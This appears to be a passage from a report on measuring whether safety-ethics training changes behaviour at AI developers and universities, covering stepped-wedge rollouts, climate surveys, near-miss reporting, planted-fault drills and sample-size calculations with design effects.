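The Toronto team has come closest to studying behaviour. *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative*, a page from the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute, describes a multi-year study that compares students who took the modules with students who did not, including during internships and work placements. Horton and colleagues (2024) examined whether the modules led students to learn more about ethics on their own and helped them recognise and deal with ethical issues at work. They concluded that the modules can have this kind of effect but called for further research.

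Students who have learned to describe a problem as ethical may report more such problems without handling them any differently. Placements are also a limited test of whether students will speak up, because a student who is there for a few months and hopes for a job offer has little power over a release and a strong reason to keep quiet. She may notice far more than she is willing to say, so a department that wants to know what its teaching achieved would have to ask her both what she noticed and what she said.

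## Measuring whether a training programme works

To find out whether a course changed how people behave, an evaluator needs measurements from before the course and a comparison group that has not yet had the training. She has to arrange both before the first session, because starting on the last day would leave her able to do little more than ask people whether they liked the course.

### Planning the evaluation

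The first step is to describe the behaviour the company wants in a way that somebody could check. For example, the company might want engineers to tell the safety team within one working day when they see a test result that contradicts earlier ones. A goal such as "engineers take safety seriously" is too vague to check.

The evaluator then chooses measures at several of Kirkpatrick's levels, because each can mislead in its own way.

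| Level | Measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Which exercises people found useful | Straight after the session |
| Learning | Engineers sort ten test results into sound and suspicious ones | Before training and three months after |
| Behaviour | Share of engineers who report a planted fault | Before training and every quarter |
| Results | Serious incidents | Continuously |

Surveys of safety climate and counts of near-miss reports can add to other measures of whether a training programme works. An evaluator should take the baseline more than once, since a single month may be unusual.

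The company should also write down in advance what would count as failure. If the training has no effect, and each of six unrelated measures has a 5 per cent chance of falsely showing an improvement, the chance that at least one will do so is about 26 per cent (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). A manager who has paid for the course will be tempted to report that measure. The plan should therefore name one main measure, the date of the final comparison and the result that would lead the company to redesign or drop the course.

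### Staggering the rollout

A company with one trainer can't teach every team at once. If it trains them in random order, the teams still waiting are a fair comparison group for those already trained. Researchers call this a stepped wedge trial.

| | January to March | April to June | July to September | October to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams 1–4 | Untrained | Trained | Trained | Trained |
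| Teams 5–8 | Untrained | Untrained | Trained | Trained |
| Teams 9–12 | Untrained | Untrained | Untrained | Trained |

Suppose a serious accident at another developer makes the news in April and engineers everywhere become more careful. Teams 1–4 will do better than in March even if their course was useless. Comparing them with teams 5–12 in the same quarter avoids crediting the course for that improvement, because the news reached both groups.

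Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015) explain in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* that most analyses combine both comparisons and adjust for changes over time. They recommend relying mainly on periods that include both trained and untrained groups, so the last quarter in the table adds little. They also see no ethical justification for making some groups wait if the main purpose is research and the benefit is already certain, but this objection doesn't apply to a company that has to teach in stages anyway.

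Managers may undermine the design by asking for their groups to be trained early or late, much as regional directors influenced the training dates of the Veterans Affairs hospitals. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* says that groups ideally should not know when their turn will come, but may need time to prepare. A few weeks' notice would be a reasonable compromise.

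### Completion rates and knowledge tests

A completion rate doesn't measure what people learned. Comparing people who finished the course with people who didn't can also mislead, because careful people are more likely to finish. The evaluator should compare everyone who was due to have the training by a certain date, including those who skipped it, with everyone who was not.

Knowledge tests are more useful, but people can know more without having fewer accidents. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled 90 studies of factors linked to safe behaviour and accidents. On a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no relationship, safety knowledge had a strong correlation of 0.61 with safe behaviour, but in many of the studies workers rated their own knowledge and behaviour. Its correlation with accidents and injuries was only −0.11, meaning that people who knew more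 tended to have slightly fewer, and chance could explain that result. It comes from just three samples with 461 people in total, so it doesn't prove that knowledge is useless.

A good test mixes sound results with suspicious ones and uses new questions each time, or people will remember the answers.

### Safety climate surveys

In a climate survey, staff rate how far they agree with a series of statements, usually on a five-point scale. The hard part is writing statements that are only about the workplace. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) asked four specialists to judge 29 questionnaires against Dov Zohar's definition of climate as employees' perceptions of policies, procedures and practices concerning safety. The questionnaires had between 3 and 69 items, and many included items on other subjects, most often how dangerous the job is.

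Asking about danger can make a survey look better at predicting accidents than it is, because people in dangerous jobs both report more danger and get hurt more often. At an AI company, the item "The models I work on could cause serious harm" has the same fault. "I care about safety" describes the respondent rather than the safety climate. "My manager would delay a release if I found a serious problem" is a better item because it does describe the climate, and Beus and colleagues found that perceived management commitment was the most reliable predictor of later injuries.

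The evaluator should average the answers by team. Christian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between a group's shared climate and its accidents, but only −0.14 for one person's perception. Differences in climate were therefore associated with about 15 per cent of the variation in accidents between groups (0.39² ≈ 0.15). Part of the gap between the two correlations may be statistical because, as Beus and colleagues point out, most individuals have no accidents in a given period, which leaves little to predict.

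These correlations don't show that a better climate prevents accidents. Only 12 of the 90 studies followed people over time. When Beus and colleagues separated studies by whether the injuries or the climate survey came first, past injuries predicted a group's climate better (−0.29) than climate predicted later injuries (−0.24). The difference is tiny, but it suggests that accidents also change what people think of their workplace. If a company surveys its staff just after an incident, trains them and surveys them again six months later, the score may recover even if the course had no effect.

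Anonymity affects the answers too. The EU code's Measure 8.3 mentions anonymous surveys, but leaving out names isn't enough in a team of eight. If a manager sees the average for the whole team and the average for its seven men, he can calculate the only woman's answer. The company should not publish results for very small groups, or figures from which readers can calculate them. Complete anonymity also prevents the evaluator from matching each person's answers before and after training. Giving each person a private code, and keeping the list that links codes to names outside the company, solves this but requires staff to trust whoever holds the list.

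### Near-miss reports

If near-miss reports rise after training, staff may have become more candid or the work may have become more dangerous. Suppose a company receives 40 reports in the quarter before training and 60 in the quarter after. If 200 near misses occurred in each quarter, the share that staff reported rose from 20 to 30 per cent. But if staff still reported 20 per cent, the number of near misses rose from 200 to 300.

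A count of incident reports can reveal little about safety, as English hospitals show. They sent 66,931 reports to a new national database between 2003 and 2005, and about 1.1 million in a single year by 2013, mostly because more staff were using the database. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) found no relationship between a hospital organisation's reporting rate in 2011 and its death rate, after adjusting for how ill patients were. It also found no clear relationship between the reporting rate and how many staff said they had recently seen an incident.

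Reporting rates were somewhat higher where staff said that their employer encouraged reporting (correlation of 0.26), told them about incidents (0.23) and kept reports confidential (0.17), and lower where they said it punished those involved (−0.18). These correlations are weak and don't establish causation, but they fit the conclusion of *Getting the whole story* that reported incidents often reflect an organisation's culture of reporting rather than its actual pattern of unsafe care.

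A company should therefore never set a target for fewer reports. It can learn more from how quickly people report, how many reports get an answer, and whether reports come from every team. It can also compare reports with a source that doesn't depend on staff, such as user complaints or automatic records of an AI agent's actions.

An evaluator can also plant faults to estimate the true number of near misses. If engineers report 30 per cent of the planted faults and 60 real near misses, the true number may be about 60 / 0.3 = 200. This estimate is rough because it holds only if the planted faults are about as easy to notice as real ones.

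### Why accidents are too rare to use

Suppose a company expects four serious incidents a year. It trains everyone, and the next year it has two. The board may conclude that the training halved the number of incidents.

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events occur independently at a steady average rate. If training had no effect and the average were still four incidents a year, the chance of no incidents in a year would be 1.8 per cent, of one 7.3 per cent and of two 14.7 per cent. These add up to about 24 per cent, so nearly one ineffective course in four would be followed by a year with two incidents or fewer.

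The board could just as easily make the opposite mistake. If training halved the average to two, the company would still have a 32 per cent chance of three or more incidents. To detect a halving reliably, it would need more than ten years of records before the training and as many after it, by which time it would be building quite different systems.

Even accident counts depend on what people report. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees fail to report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus. The company should investigate every serious incident to learn from it, but it shouldn't use the yearly accident count to judge a course.

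### Drills with planted faults

In a planted-fault drill, the evaluator puts a known problem into ordinary work and records who reports it. She might give each engineer a test summary in which the model's score rose sharply because somebody removed the hardest questions. The rules should define what counts as a catch, such as a report to the safety team within one working day. Somebody must also be ready to remove the fault before it affects a real decision.

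Drills measure behaviour directly, but the choice of fault can affect the results more than the training does, as the choice of email did in the California phishing study. The evaluator should therefore give trained and untrained teams the same faults in each round, at about the same time because people warn their friends. She should also count false alarms, because a course that makes engineers report everything would raise the catch rate and exhaust the safety team.

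The number of people needed is larger than most managers would guess. Suppose 40 per cent of untrained engineers catch the fault and the company hopes that training will raise this to 60 per cent. It wants 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of that size if it is real. It also tests at the 5 per cent level, accepting a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference when none exists. The standard formula for comparing two percentages uses the values 1.96 for the 5 per cent level and 0.84 for the power, and 0.5 as the average of the two catch rates:

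n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

The company needs about 97 trained and 97 untrained people if each person's result is independent of everyone else's. The results won't be independent if the company trains whole teams, because teammates share a manager, talk to one another and pick up the same habits. Eight people from one team therefore provide less information than eight from different teams.

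Dreyhaupt, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, explain how to allow for this. The intraclass correlation is the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between teams. At 0, teammates are no more alike than strangers, and at 1 they all get the same result. The design effect is the number by which the evaluator has to multiply the sample:

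design effect = 1 + (team size − 1) × intraclass correlation

With teams of 8 and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7. The company needs 97 × 1.7 ≈ 165 people in each group, which means 21 teams per group and 42 in all. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the number of teams needed depends heavily on it.

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | People per group | Teams of 8 per group |
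|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 97 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 1.35 | 131 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 165 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 233 | 30 |

Even a very low correlation within schools or teams matters when they are large. In an example from *Intracluster correlation coefficients in a large cluster randomized vaccine trial in schools*, a correlation of 0.008 among 50 pupils per school raises the required sample from 4,644 to 6,465 pupils per group. Adding teams helps more than enlarging them, because at a correlation of 0.1 no team, however large, can provide as much information as 10 independent people.

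The calculation also helps to define failure. With 21 teams in each group, the measured difference has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If trained and untrained teams do equally well, the company can rule out the 20-point improvement it hoped for, but not a 10-point one. A sensible rule, written down beforehand, would be to redesign the course if the results rule out a 20-point improvement, and to call the result inconclusive and run another round if the results are consistent with both a 20-point improvement and none.

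### What a smaller company can do

A company with 120 research engineers has only 15 teams of eight. If it trained half of those teams, it would have at best about a 40 per cent chance of detecting the rise from 40 to 60 per cent. It could improve that chance in several ways.

- **Score people instead of passing or failing them.** A pass or fail discards information about how well each person did. If engineers look for ten or more faults and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, an improvement of similar size is an effect size of about 0.5. Detecting it takes 64 independent people per group instead of 97, or 14 teams instead of 21.
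- **Assign individuals at random within teams.** This largely removes the design effect, so 120 engineers would almost be enough if each gets a score. But trained engineers will tell their neighbours what they learned, which makes the course look less effective than it is. The method suits individual skills such as reading a test result, and is a poor choice for a course on how a team talks to its manager.
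- **Stagger the training.** Each team then also provides its own comparison. The figure of 21 teams doesn't apply here, because it assumes two separate groups measured once. Hargreaves and colleagues recommend simulating the planned study to find the right number, and note that a staggered design can need fewer teams when teammates' results are similar. Repeated drills may themselves teach people, however. *Design, rationale and analysis plan for the Stand Up for Health trial* describes a workplace study that randomly assigned 11 contact centres to five starting sequences. It was a feasibility study, so it is a better model for organising a rollout than for proving an effect.
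- **Share a drill with other companies.** Four developers with 12 teams each could answer a question that none could answer alone, if they used the same faults and scoring rules.

A company with 30 engineers cannot do any of this convincingly. It should still run drills, fix the problems they reveal and avoid quoting the catch rate as proof that training works.

### What a university can measure

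Universities have the same problem with groups because students in a seminar share a teacher. With seminars of 20 and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. Detecting an effect size of 0.5 in exam scores would take 10 seminars with the new teaching and 10 without, or 400 students. Detecting a rise from 40 to 60 per cent in the share who pass would take 30 seminars in total. For this reason, Dreyhaupt and colleagues consider studies of pass rates almost impossible in education.

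One suggestion is to assign the new method to seminars at random and have the work marked by someone who doesn't know which seminar each student attended. If the day of the week might affect results, the university can randomise Monday's and Wednesday's seminars separately. Students in different seminars will still share material online, which this design can reduce but not prevent.

Electives attract students who already care about safety, so a fair comparison group has to come from the same applicants. When a course has more qualified applicants than places, the university could fill some of the places by lottery. A teacher of another subject could later give the lottery's winners and losers the same task, such as analysing a data set with a misleading result. Waiting a term before setting the task would show whether the habits taught in the course lasted beyond the exam.

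### Who should hold the data

Staff are unlikely to admit that they ignore a safety rule if their manager might read the answer. It is probably best for someone outside the company, such as a university research group, to hold the data under a contract that gives managers only team or company averages. Internal auditors who report to the board are cheaper, though staff may trust them less. Neither the human resources department nor anyone who decides pay should see individual answers or drill results.

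The holder should explain the limits of confidentiality before collecting anything. It can't safely promise total secrecy, because a court or regulator may be able to demand the records. Someone may also describe an urgent hazard in a survey comment. The holder needs a way to pass on the hazard without the person's name, and should tell staff in advance that it will do this.

Keeping individual staff answers confidential should not allow the company to hide the overall results. Whoever holds the survey responses should send the averages directly to the board, including bad ones, under a contract that does not let managers edit them first. This would matter more if regulators followed Wasil and colleagues, who want developers to prove that their risks are acceptably low and suggest safety culture as part of the evidence. A company that needed a good safety climate score before it could release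 a model would have a strong reason to coach its staff on the answers.
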